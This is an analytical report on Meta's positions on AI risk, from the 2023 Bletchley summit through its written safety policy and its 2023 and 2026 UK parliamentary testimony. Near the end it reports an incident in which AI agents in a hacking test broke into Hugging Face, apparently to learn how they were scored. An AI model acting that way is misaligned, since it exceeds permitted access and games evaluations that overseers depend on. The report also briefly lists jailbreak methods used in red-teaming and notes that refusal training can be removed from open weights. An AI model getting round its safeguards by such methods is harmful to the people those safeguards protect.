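Whether work on remote catastrophes competes with work on present harms depends on what is scarce. Martin thought AI raised separate problems with separate remedies. If he was right, a specialist in pathogens would not otherwise have been working on deepfakes. Ministers' time is scarcer, but how much of it a remote catastrophe deserves depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how long the preparations take. So Clegg could not rely on the argument about attention alone. He still had to show that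 the danger was improbable or that governments could safely begin later.

The delegates agreed with Clegg about current systems but not about the implications. Teo's group found these systems fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at planning towards a goal and could do little in the real world. It expected later models to improve in all three respects. Because the group could not rule out an existential threat, it thought governments might have to consider restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause.

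The findings on misuse were less favorable to Meta. In July, Clegg had answered a question about weapons by pointing out that Llama 2 couldn't build one. Champagne's group asked whether models made attacks easier, and thought the best ones already made them slightly easier. This is little evidence about Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4, but the concern was no longer only about models that didn't exist.

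The roundtables also discussed open release. Yi Zeng's group accepted that it helps transparency and research, but warned that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities once it is released. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, reported from her session that people needed to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly". This was the most important subject at Bletchley for Meta, and the hosts left it for later meetings without deciding against open release.

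### The Bletchley Declaration

Only governments agreed to the Declaration: 28 countries, including China and the United States, plus the European Union. They wrote in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed the danger to misuse and "unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They called understanding these risks "especially urgent" because AI was changing quickly and unpredictably.

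Parts of the declaration also fit Clegg's position. Before turning to frontier AI, it covers privacy, fairness, bias and deceptive content, all of which the signatories called "critically important". They also supported a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear, and the signatories did not say how likely a catastrophe was.

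Any document that China, the United States and the EU can all agree on will be vague, so the wording of the Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence of how great the risk is. It is better evidence of what governments were prepared to take seriously. Clegg had spoken of predictions that might get in the way of real work, but the governments treated the same possibilities as a reason to start work soon.

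### Meta joins the testing agreement

A smaller group met on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Meta among the participants. The other companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Ten countries and the EU took part, and China did not.

The official accounts differ on how much the companies promised. In the agreed statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, covering national security, safety and societal risks. They also acknowledged that developers and others should rigorously assess new models before and after deployment. According to the chair's summary, published the same day, they had "agreed to state-led testing" before release, and the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. A UK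 government press release went further and presented the plan as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging safety. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that Sunak said governments shouldn't rely on companies "to mark their own homework", and that the agreement was non-binding.

The agreed statement is the safest guide because the companies were party to it, and it is the softest of the three. It sets no deadline, specifies no test result that would stop a release, and doesn't settle what access testers would get. Governments took on a role in seeing that models developed in their own countries were tested, which for Meta meant mainly the United States. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution and aimed to have a testing process ready for the models due in 2024.

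The timing of tests mattered more for Meta than for most of the other companies, because Meta couldn't recall published weights if a later test found something alarming. The statement covers tests before and after release but doesn't distinguish companies that can act on a late result from those that can't.

The agreement also reflected Meta's changed standing with the government, which had left Meta out when it named three frontier laboratories in June. By November it counted Meta as a leading frontier developer, one of seven that had published safety policies before the summit.

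Joining the scheme did not contradict Clegg's objection to regulating the technology by statute, because the arrangement was voluntary and had no penalties. It is harder to reconcile with his warning about "hand-waving new institutions," because the scheme relied on a new institution to examine models before release. It is also harder to reconcile with his preference for regulating uses, since testing a model for dangerous capabilities is oversight of the model itself. Similarly, in July Meta made its White House commitments two days after his radio interview.

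By joining the agreement, Meta accepted in writing that testing for severe risks should begin with the next generation of models. This doesn't prove that its leaders privately feared a catastrophe, because companies join such agreements for many reasons, including to avoid the embarrassment of being the only one to stay out.

#### Whether regulation was premature

Clegg's preference for rules on uses had support in Britain. Participants in the government's consultations had backed regulating outcomes rather than technologies, arguing that rigid technical rules quickly go out of date. Regulating outcomes works well for many harms. If a bank uses a biased model to refuse loans, a regulator can identify and fine the bank, whatever model it used.

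Use-level rules work badly for the worst kinds of misuse. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and someone willing to do it won't be put off by another rule about using AI. If a model does help, a government can act reliably only before that person gets hold of it. Use-level rules therefore cover most of what Clegg called proximate challenges but little of what worried Champagne's roundtable. How much that matters depends on how soon models become useful for such crimes.

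Other people at Bletchley wanted to go much further than Meta. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some proposed that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or should begin testing during training. Participants in Donelan's roundtable on developers called company policies "just the baseline" and wanted better ones within months. None of this became policy at the summit, and the hosts recorded the more ambitious ideas as matters for later.

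### Clegg's verdict in 2024

In the spring of 2024, Clegg focused on who should control AI. City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept* reported that he told an audience at Meta's London offices that leaving it in the "clammy hands" of a few rich Californian companies was "not going to stick". Meta is itself a very large Californian company, but Clegg's point was that it gave its models away.

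Clegg gave his fullest account of Bletchley later in 2023 at Chatham House, a London foreign affairs institute, which published the transcript as *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*. He remembered a "rain-soaked get together" and said he had complained about it to Sunak and Dowden in person. He had asked them whether the "wall-to-wall coverage" had made an imaginary Mrs Miggins, of 56 Orchard Close, like AI better or fear it more. He said she was "a lot more worried than before".

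In November 2023 Clegg feared that talk of catastrophe would crowd out work on present harms such as disinformation. At Chatham House he had a new complaint, that it would crowd out the benefits, such as better medical diagnosis, new antibiotics, personalised teaching and a way out of Britain's long productivity problem. He wanted ministers to make the case for these benefits and every Whitehall department to work out how to use AI.

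Clegg offered no polling to support his remark about Mrs Miggins, but his point about the coverage is plausible. Martin, who admired the summit, thought Sunak had struggled to balance the two messages. He quoted a newspaper headline in which the prime minister told people not to be alarmist about AI while admitting it could be as dangerous as nuclear war. The agenda was better balanced than the headlines. One of the summit's five objectives was to show how AI could do good, and Dowden had chaired a session that focused on its opportunities.

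Clegg also told the Chatham House audience that safety work was important, and that the "distant apocalypse" was something "which might happen". He had not conceded as much in the interviews. He immediately added that the technology was "way more stupid and rudimentary than people think it is" and called language models "guessing machines", repeating the auto-fill argument of July 2023.

Clegg reasoned more carefully about the benefits. He said that if "even half or a fraction" of the "breathless predictions" about productivity came true, Britain should be grabbing hold of AI. By this reasoning, a modest chance of a large gain is enough to justify acting now. The same reasoning applies to a modest chance of a large loss, but Clegg didn't apply it to catastrophe or explain why he treated the two differently.

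After India, Indonesia, the EU, Britain and France had voted, Clegg also acknowledged that it was "striking how little effect AI has had at a systemic level" on elections, the near-term danger he had pressed on governments before Bletchley. He warned that this could change overnight, and the American vote was still to come. He mocked predictions from late 2023 and early 2024 that AI would upend democracy in 2024. His own warning had been milder, and some of the preparation he asked for may have helped. But when he told governments to put present problems ahead of speculative ones, AI interference in the 2024 elections was itself a prediction, and by his own account it had so far had very little effect.

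## What Meta told the UK government in writing before the summit

In September 2023, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading AI developers to describe their safety policies in writing. The British government published the replies, including Meta's, on Friday 27 October, five days before the summit opened and in the same week that Clegg compared fears of AI to fears of the bicycle. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates Meta's reply to 20 October in its entry *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)*.

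### Nine areas and 42 practices

The UK government asked the companies to cover nine areas and posted replies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On the same day officials issued a companion list, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which divided the nine areas into 42 practices:

| Area | Practices | What a company might do |
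|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 4 | Test for dangerous capabilities at several stages, with outside evaluators |
| Reporting and information sharing | 3 | Tell governments and others about models and their risks |
| Security, including model weights | 8 | Guard against theft by outsiders and staff |
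| Reporting of vulnerabilities | 3 | Let outsiders report faults |
| Identifying AI-generated material | 3 | Develop watermarks and databases of output |
| Research on AI risks | 4 | Study the risks and publish the results |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | Filter requests, restrict users, withdraw a model |
| Controls on training data | 4 | Check the data for dangerous, private or biased material |

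Six of these areas matched promises that companies had made at the White House in July. The government added the other three: capability scaling, misuse and training data.

The newest idea was capability scaling, in which a developer decides beforehand what level of risk would be unacceptable, writes down the safeguards a model needs at each threshold, and prepares to stop training or withhold the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Officials wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They also suggested setting the thresholds low, because a model might overshoot them.

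The UK government described its list as a potential "menu" and did not require any company to adopt it. Officials thought open release might sometimes benefit researchers enough to outweigh the risks, but they classed it as "irreversible deployment" and advised developers to try small or reversible releases first.

### What Meta said about testing

Meta's fullest answer was about its tests of Llama 2, which covered three categories of risk: criminal activities such as terrorism and human trafficking; hateful and harmful activities, including discrimination and self-harm; and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. In each category, testers tried to get around the model's refusals with methods such as false premises, deliberate misspellings, role play and languages other than English.

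Meta devoted one sentence to weapons. It said it had run specific tests of whether its models could "facilitate the production of weapons", such as nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated".

Unlike Clegg's July remark about bioweapons, this statement addressed whether a model makes a weapon easier to produce. But "marginal" could mean that Llama 2 gave almost no help, or that it gave a little more than a search engine would. Meta didn't describe the tests, the testers' expertise or what they compared the model with, so an official couldn't tell which was true.

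"Mitigated" is also doubtful if Meta only trained Llama 2 to refuse, since users of an open-weight model can undo that training. The UK government had anticipated this problem and suggested giving outside evaluators a version of the model without its safety measures and letting them retrain it. Meta did not say whether anyone had tested Llama 2 for weapons risks in that condition.

Meta's red-teamers were employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Meta had also submitted Llama 2 to DEFCON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people attacked models from several companies in August. Llama 2 had already been out for about a month, so Meta could use anything the hackers found only to improve later versions.

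### The rest of the reply

On sharing information, Meta listed the public documents it had released with Llama 2: a research paper, a model card summarising the model's training and limits, a developer guide, and a licence with a list of prohibited uses. But the government's list also covered information that a company might give only to governments, such as a justification before a training run begins, and Meta offered nothing of that kind.

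Meta gave outsiders separate channels for reporting faults in the model, risky output, security problems and breaches of the licence. One of its nine answers reads, in full, "See response above". Judging by what the other answers cover, this was the answer on preventing and monitoring misuse. The text above it describes feedback channels and the benefits of openness. Someone using Llama 2 to commit a crime is unlikely to report it, so those channels would catch misuse only if another person noticed and reported it.

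Meta was more specific about weights it had not yet released. It promised to treat the unreleased weights of frontier models as "core intellectual property", limit access to staff whose jobs required it, watch for insider threats, and work in an environment secure enough to reduce the risk of "unapproved release". This was a substantive commitment, and it was relevant because the first Llama's weights had leaked. But it protects the public only until Meta approves a release, and Meta didn't explain how it would make that decision.

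In its answer on AI-generated material, Meta discussed its consumer products. It put visible watermarks on pictures made with its AI assistant and was working on adding hidden information about their origin. Under research, it cited Open Loop, a programme that tries out draft AI rules with companies and policymakers, and a new community for academics studying large language models.

Meta discussed its training data almost entirely in terms of privacy. It said it had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from public sources, left out its own users' data, and excluded some sites known to contain a lot of personal information. The government had also suggested checking for material that could make a model more dangerous, such as information on making weapons. Meta did not say whether it had looked for any.

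"Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", Meta also conceded in its reply, before praising an open approach for the models that were. It gave no criterion for deciding which models were appropriate, so the government could conclude that Meta might keep some future model closed, but couldn't predict which one.

### No threshold for stopping

Meta gave no capability threshold, no test result that would make it withhold a model, and no plan for a pause. The closest it came to an answer on capability scaling was a passage calling the White House commitments "an important first step in ensuring responsible guardrails" as "we look towards a future with increasingly capable systems". The passage appears four times, almost word for word, with "systems" changed to "models" in the last version.

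In its reply, Meta gave details about Llama 2, which it had already released, but repeated its July promises when the question was about frontier models. The government had added three areas to those promises. Meta gave no plan for capability scaling, responded on misuse with a cross-reference, and responded on training data by discussing privacy.

Only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were working on theirs, and Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's. Meta did not say it was writing one, but it later published a risk framework.

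The gap mattered more at Meta than at companies that hosted their models, because Meta couldn't withdraw a model after releasing it. Officials therefore needed to know how Meta would decide what to release.

### The reply and Clegg's speeches

In its written reply, Meta said the White House commitments balanced "today's concerns and the potential risks of the future", and it called the summit an "excellent opportunity" to work on what the next generation of models might require. It didn't call existential fears premature or compare them with earlier panics. It also didn't repeat what Clegg was telling audiences that week, that speculation about the future was getting in the way of present problems.

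Meta also did not say that the fears were justified. It did not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, and it referred to future risks only in broad terms, so its reply is compatible with what Clegg was saying.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that the government had asked what Meta did, while broadcasters had asked Clegg what he thought. If AGORA's date is right, Meta had finished the reply before Clegg's interview on the first morning of the summit, so it wasn't written to correct his remarks. Still, officials who read only the reply would have thought Meta was more concerned about future models than listeners to the *Today* programme did.

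### The Cambridge-led scores

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers led from Cambridge, scored every company except Inflection on the 42 practices. They gave a company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people scored or checked each item independently.

| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
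|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | Security of weights; misuse |

Meta came last, with an F on the reviewers' scale. It did well on research into AI risks, but part of that section was easy to satisfy. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too vaguely.

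There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these scores. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review and published the scores before the summit was over. They graded what companies wrote, so a company with sound practices and a terse policy team would do badly. Anthropic lost points mainly because it seems to have taken a question about all training data to be about users' data only, so the lost points are weak evidence of how it handles the rest. The reviewers also called the 42 practices "best practice", but the UK government said in its 27 October press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, that best practices for frontier AI safety "have not yet been established".

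The strongest argument in Meta's defence is that it could not follow some of the practices. The government said that it had written the misuse section for models that companies host themselves, and that developers of open models could not use many of the section's methods.

Even without the six misuse practices, Meta would score well below the top four companies. Its 48% is about 40 points out of 84, and those practices carry 12 points. If Meta scored nothing on them, dropping them would raise its score to 56%, which might put it ahead of Amazon. OpenAI, the lowest of the top four, would lose the most from the change if it had full marks for misuse, and it would still have about 69%. Open release therefore can't account for the whole gap unless it also excuses Meta's marks on security.

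The reviewers connected the marks Meta lost in both sections to its stance on open release. The connection is clear for misuse but weaker for security, since a company can vet its staff and protect its weights before release whatever it plans to do with them afterwards. Meta had described some of those protections. None of the six companies met the reviewers' standard on preparing to withdraw a model quickly, so although that standard looks unfair to Meta, it did not set Meta apart.

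A practice may also be worth marking even when a developer cannot follow it, because a dangerous model does the same harm whether the developer neglected to monitor its users or had no means of doing so. For a weak model such as Llama 2, a low mark on misuse may not matter much, and the government thought open access to low-risk models could improve safety. The mark matters more as models improve, and Meta had not said at what point a low one would concern it.

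### A harsher verdict from MIRI

As the summit began, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, by Nate Soares with contributions from Matthew Gray. MIRI is an American non-profit that regards smarter-than-human AI as an extreme danger and wants an indefinite halt to work on it. Soares gave every company an F, though he rated some much higher than others. He wrote that Meta had "the worst stated policy, far worse than Amazon's".

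Soares judged Meta this harshly largely because of his views on open release. He believed that it already does more harm than good, and that at some point, "possibly next year", models will be capable enough that publishing their weights practically guarantees human extinction. Anyone who believes this will rank Meta last as the leading advocate of open weights, however well it describes safeguards such as watermarks, so readers who find the premise implausible needn't accept the ranking. Soares also said that he had only skimmed the policies.

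Gray, who had read them more closely, disagreed with Soares about the order of several companies but also put Meta last by a wide margin. He wrote that Meta "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points", meaning that it disputed the government's questions when it should have answered them. That seems a fair description of the passages that respond to questions about risk by citing the advantages of openness, but it fits the answers on testing and unreleased weights less well.

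The Cambridge-led reviewers checked companies' policies against the government's list, while MIRI's Soares and Gray judged whether the policies were good. The two groups' agreement about Meta therefore carries some weight, although Soares and Gray knew the reviewers' ranking when they published their own. Soares also thought companies' behaviour mattered much more than their written answers, and he wanted governments to appoint independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each laboratory.

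Gray noted that Microsoft's policy never mentioned biological or nuclear risks or catastrophes of any kind. That comparison favours Meta, which had told the government that it tested for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, even though its use of "marginal" was vague. Microsoft still scored 75% in the Cambridge-led review, compared with 48% for Meta.

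## Meta's testimony to parliaments, 2023–2026

Twelve days after the Bletchley summit ended, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, testified to a House of Lords committee. In February 2026 he testified to the UK Parliament again, before a joint committee of both Houses. These hearings are better evidence of Meta's position than a radio interview because members could press him on his answers, which Parliament published in full. Microsoft also sent a witness to both hearings, so members could compare the two companies' answers to the same questions.

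### The House of Lords, November 2023

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was studying large language models. Its other witness on 14 November was Owen Larter, who ran Microsoft's public policy on responsible AI. Lord Hall began by asking both men to separate hype from reality and say what the next few years would bring, according to the corrected transcript, *Large language models* (2023).

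Sherman predicted that models would run on less computing power, work in more languages, and process both text and pictures. Larter agreed that models would process pictures, but said that increasingly capable frontier models would bring risks that regulation had to address.

Sherman raised the subject of risk when Hall asked about Britain's opportunities. He called the Bletchley summit "a seminal moment for the next phase of artificial intelligence" and said nobody could have the benefits without "thinking up front about managing the risks". He wanted governments to name the specific risks that worried them and agree on how to test for each. Before the summit, Clegg had been less enthusiastic because he feared that speculation would crowd out present problems.

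The two men sounded more alike on the distant future. Sherman said of "sci-fi-style superintelligence" that "by most accounts we are pretty far away from that", though he said people obviously needed to think about it. He didn't say whose accounts he meant or how many years "pretty far" was, so the committee couldn't check the estimate.

### Why Meta publishes its models

The Bishop of Leeds asked whether open or closed models struck the better balance between innovation and risk. Sherman favoured open models because small businesses and researchers can't afford to build a large model themselves, and because outside developers improve a published model faster than one company could. He said much of the internet runs on open-source software that people consider secure because it is open. He also thought governments and researchers could hold companies to account more easily if they could see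 how the models worked.

He had a good example of outside improvement. LLaMA 1 had needed a lot of computing power until people outside Meta got it to run on a laptop. This also let people run it where no company could monitor them.

The comparison with internet software is weaker. Open-source software becomes secure when people read the code, find a flaw and send out a corrected version. A language model consists mostly of numbers that nobody can read the way they read code, and anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it.

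Sherman then said Meta was "not dogmatic about this idea of open source" and had sometimes decided against it. Later in the session he gave the example of a voice-generation system that Meta's research laboratory had withheld. This was more specific than Meta's written reply to the government in October, which had conceded that some models should stay closed but hadn't named one. But Sherman didn't explain why the laboratory had withheld the system, so the example doesn't show much about what Meta would do with a language model that could give dangerous information about weapons.

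The bishop also quoted Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's new AI Safety Institute, as saying that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch". Sherman admitted that open release brought "additional challenges" and said developers had to assess a model before releasing it. The steps they took in response "might include not releasing or releasing in a more limited way", but he did not say which test results would lead Meta to hold a model back. He told Baroness Harding that nobody could agree on what a frontier model was and that defining thresholds for higher risk was an important task, though Meta's October reply had contained none.

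Larter was clearer about the limits he would put on publishing models. He said the next generation of frontier models might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and that it "may likely not be appropriate" to publish models with such risks. Microsoft had little to lose by saying so, since it backed OpenAI, which kept its leading models closed.

### Could Meta recall an unsafe model?

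The hardest question for a company that publishes its model weights came from Baroness Stowell, the chair, who asked whether a developer could stop the spread of a model found to be unsafe, or recall it as a manufacturer recalls a product.

"It depends on what the technology is and how it is being used," Sherman replied. He said the main thing was to think about safety before release. After that, he said, companies that build products with a model have their own work to do, such as training it further for a particular purpose and filtering its output. Meta had published a Responsible Use Guide with LLaMA to help them. He also mentioned acceptable-use policies and licence terms.

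Sherman's answer, "It depends", is true of Meta's products as a whole, since Meta can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers. But he took his examples from LLaMA, and for an open-weight model the answer was no, which he didn't say. Meta can't use a guide, filter or licence to bring back a copy that somebody has downloaded, and these measures work mainly on people who want to behave well.

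PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reported that the two companies had dodged the question "almost entirely" and that Larter "did not respond at all". The criticism is fair to Sherman but not to Larter, because Stowell was short of time and proposed to move on unless Larter had something "really exciting" and different to add, and he agreed. Larter would have found the question easier than Sherman did when it came to the models Microsoft hosts, though he had also told the committee that Microsoft published some of its own.

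### Licences or self-assessment

Harding asked how these models should be regulated. Larter wanted existing laws to cover AI applications, and a licensing regime to cover future frontier models more capable than those of the day. To get a licence, a developer would have to show that it had tested the model thoroughly, dealt with the risks it found and protected the model against theft. Operators of the supercomputers that train such models would also need licences.

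Sherman agreed "broadly" but objected to licences, saying only large companies could manage the overhead of getting approval in advance. He preferred a legal duty on developers to assess their own models before release, document the results and meet extra requirements if a model crossed a threshold. Harding compared this with company accounts, which have to follow a clear standard but aren't signed off by the government. Sherman said that was "exactly right" and that a regulator could "come behind" and check the work.

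Sherman went further than Clegg, who had said on the radio that he would rather regulate uses of AI. Sherman accepted a compulsory assessment before release, which is model-level regulation, so long as no official had to approve the model first.

His objection about competition has some merit, because a licensing office can favour the companies whose experts it consults, and a threshold that covers only the largest companies today may cover smaller ones once training gets cheaper. But Larter was proposing licences only for models beyond the best of 2023. Epoch, a research group, told the committee in writing that state-of-the-art models could cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop over the next three years. A company that can raise that much can afford to apply for a licence.

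Nobody at the hearing pointed out that a company can correct its accounts after an inspector finds a mistake, but Meta can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. A regulator that then found a gap in Meta's assessment could fine the company but couldn't undo the release. To prevent such a release, the regulator would have to review the assessment beforehand and have the power to block publication, which is close to the licensing that Sherman opposed.

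Both companies wanted to spread liability along the supply chain. In Sherman's version, a model's builder would answer for the training data and for being honest about what the model can do, the company that puts it in a product would answer for whether it suits the purpose, and users would answer for irresponsible use.

| Question in November 2023 | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | In favour, but "not dogmatic" | In favour, but probably not for highly capable frontier models |
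| Recalling an unsafe model | "It depends" | No answer, as the chair moved on |
| Licences for the most capable models | Against; developers should assess their own models and a regulator should check | For, covering both models and supercomputers |
| Liability | Shared along the supply chain | Shared along the supply chain |

Members spent much of the remaining time on copyright. When Lord Foster asked whether Meta had trained its models on copyrighted material, Sherman said he was "not the right person" to address specific data.

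### What the Lords concluded in 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its findings in *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. Members supported the government's overall approach but thought it had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term harms. They called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate priorities.

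That part of the report was close to Clegg's view, but the committee was much more worried about disasters short of extinction. The government's own scale defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The members judged one unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out, and they called the lack of agreed warning signs an "intelligence blind spot". Although they criticised the government's focus as too narrow, they also recommended compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, because relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve".

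They thought closed models risked concentrating power in a few companies, while open models offered fewer options for recall and repair. They described how, after the first LLaMA leaked onto the online forum 4chan, users had reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded take-down notices. The harm was limited, but the episode is a better answer to Stowell's question about recall than the one Sherman gave.

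Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if it could freeze them at their current abilities, but he worried about how the next generation would help malicious people. He thus accepted Meta's case for Llama 2 but left open whether it would hold for later models.

It is unclear whether Sherman persuaded the committee, because he was one of 41 expert witnesses and others had made similar arguments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained of "speculative claims of AI risk", and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said big companies might distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Members cited Sherman on a technical point about fine-tuning. They also suspected that some organisations had an interest in emphasising or downplaying the dangers.

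### The Human Rights Committee, February 2026

On 25 February 2026 Sherman appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses that was examining whether British law protects people's rights against AI. The transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), is uncorrected, meaning that neither the members nor the witnesses had checked its wording. Microsoft's witness this time was Ginny Badanes, general manager of its Tech for Society programme.

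Sherman called the British approach "thoughtful and sensible" because it left AI to regulators who already knew their own sectors. He also praised the AI Security Institute, the renamed Safety Institute that Sunak had launched at Bletchley, as a "global thought leader". The institute and its counterparts abroad had recently used Llama, among other models, to work out how governments could test models together. Open weights are an advantage in this work because several governments can run the same model without negotiating for access.

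The institute can't insist on seeing a model before release, though, so Meta could praise it without committing itself to anything. It has no statutory power and developers work with it voluntarily, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, Wired-Gov's copy of the committee's later press release.

In 2026 Peter Swallow, a Labour MP, asked Sherman for the core risks to human rights. Sherman named discrimination, privacy and free expression, and added that keeping people safe was fundamental. When Swallow pointed out that Sherman had left out democracy, he said Meta "certainly" thought about it. Before the Bletchley summit, Clegg had most wanted governments to deal first with election interference.

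At the end of the session, Sir Desmond Swayne asked both witnesses what they would most like the committee to recommend. Sherman wanted investment in shared technical tools for finding and reducing risks, and encouragement for training data that represents every part of a community. Badanes wanted powerful AI systems to face risk-based obligations that would work across borders. Sherman's proposals would not require a new law. He did not repeat his 2023 support for a legal duty to assess models before release, though nobody asked him about it directly.

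Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that technology companies had told the committee they would welcome more harmonised regulatory standards worldwide. When a member put this to the witnesses, Badanes answered "Absolutely", while Sherman praised the AI summits and informal cooperation between governments, and admitted that this was "a little bit different from your question around legislation". Earlier he had said only that consistent rules would make things easier for Meta.

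### Open models as a "glass box"

Swayne had begun by asking whether people have a right to know when AI has affected a decision about them. Sherman said Meta told users when they were talking to a chatbot and published its evaluations of new models. He also said he liked to think of an open model as "a glass box instead of a black box", because anyone could examine it without having to trust Meta's account.

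People call AI a black box for two reasons. Companies keep their models secret, and nobody, including the companies, can fully explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Publishing the weights reduces the secrecy, although it doesn't reveal the training data. It also lets outside researchers study how the model works, but they still have to interpret billions of unlabeled numbers. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used "black box" in the second sense in 2024, explaining that people can't always trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

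Swayne asked about another problem. Someone turned down for a job needs to know that AI played a part and why it marked her down, and she couldn't learn either by downloading Llama.

The phrase "glass box" also covers only the models that Meta chooses to publish, so members could not safely take it as a promise about Meta's future models. Sherman said that open-sourcing was "one of our approaches", which leaves room for others. He had told the Lords in 2023 about a model that Meta had withheld, and three months before this hearing The Decoder had reported that the company was moving towards more closed development.

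### Existential risk: "extreme" and "remote"

Lord Rook cited the 2023 extinction statement, which Meta's leaders had not signed, and asked how the companies were managing such risks. Sherman answered that people talk about superintelligence as though it would arrive overnight. He expected the technology to improve gradually, with the risks and the safeguards growing together. He said "I do think that there is time" to evaluate models and build safeguards. He called risks such as extinction "extreme" but "also remote", and said companies had to spend time on "here-and-now risks" as well.

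Gradual progress would help, because testers have a fair chance of noticing danger while it is still small if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. But gradual progress can be fast, as the rise in METR's time horizons since 2023 showed.

"Remote" is also ambiguous, because it can mean unlikely or a long way off. If extinction is a long way off, governments need to know how long preparations will take. If it is unlikely, they need to know how unlikely, since even a small chance of everyone dying justifies a good deal of effort. Badanes was clearer, calling extinction a "low-probability example" that was "still extremely high risk".

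In 2023 Sherman had said superintelligence was pretty far away. He didn't repeat that in 2026, after Zuckerberg had told his staff that it was "coming into sight". Someone who believes superintelligence is near can think extinction unlikely only by trusting the safeguards. Sherman pointed to Meta's Frontier AI framework, its published policy for evaluating its most advanced models, and mentioned tests for chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity. Badanes listed these too and added "advanced autonomy" and "loss of human control", which are closer to what the people who signed the statement feared. Sherman may have meant to include them under "these kinds of things", but he didn't name them.

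#### The appeal to LeCun

Lord Alton, who chaired the session, then raised the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sherman replied that one of AI's three godfathers, Yann LeCun, had until recently been Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had said that the dangers his colleagues feared would not come from the current generation of models. Sherman added that LeCun would probably say he had bigger worries at the moment.

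The other two godfathers, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had both signed the extinction statement, so Meta can't claim that most of the three shared LeCun's view. LeCun's reason for calm also conflicts with Meta's strategy. By late 2025 he regarded large language models as a dead end, and he had left while Meta was spending heavily on them in pursuit of superintelligence. His reassurance about present models depends on their being a dead end, so it applies only if Meta's strategy fails. As in Clegg's 2023 interview, the reassurance also covers only the current generation of models.

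Sherman then described how governments and companies could test a model for dangerous abilities and, if they found any, "mitigate those risks, withdraw the model or whatever the case is". He gave Llama as an example of such testing. Meta can't withdraw Llama, but no one on the committee raised this.

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a lawyers' summary of the committee's findings, cites the incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The incident doesn't refute Sherman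 on extinction, but it does show that losing control of AI agents on a smaller scale was not a remote possibility in February 2026.

### Who pays when a model does harm

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee and attended as a guest, asked what Meta considered itself responsible for. Sherman spoke of "an immense responsibility". Onwurah summed up his answer as accepting responsibility for the impacts and outputs of Meta's AI, and he did not correct her.

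Baroness Chakrabarti then asked who should be liable if a model gave someone false legal advice or encouraged a suicidal person. Sherman described how Meta tries to prevent such harm. When she repeated the question, he said he "would not feel comfortable expressing a view on what the right legal framework is". He thought a court would have to ask who had been in the best position to guard against the harm, and that several companies or people would usually be involved. In 2023 he had been more willing to say what each of them should be responsible for.

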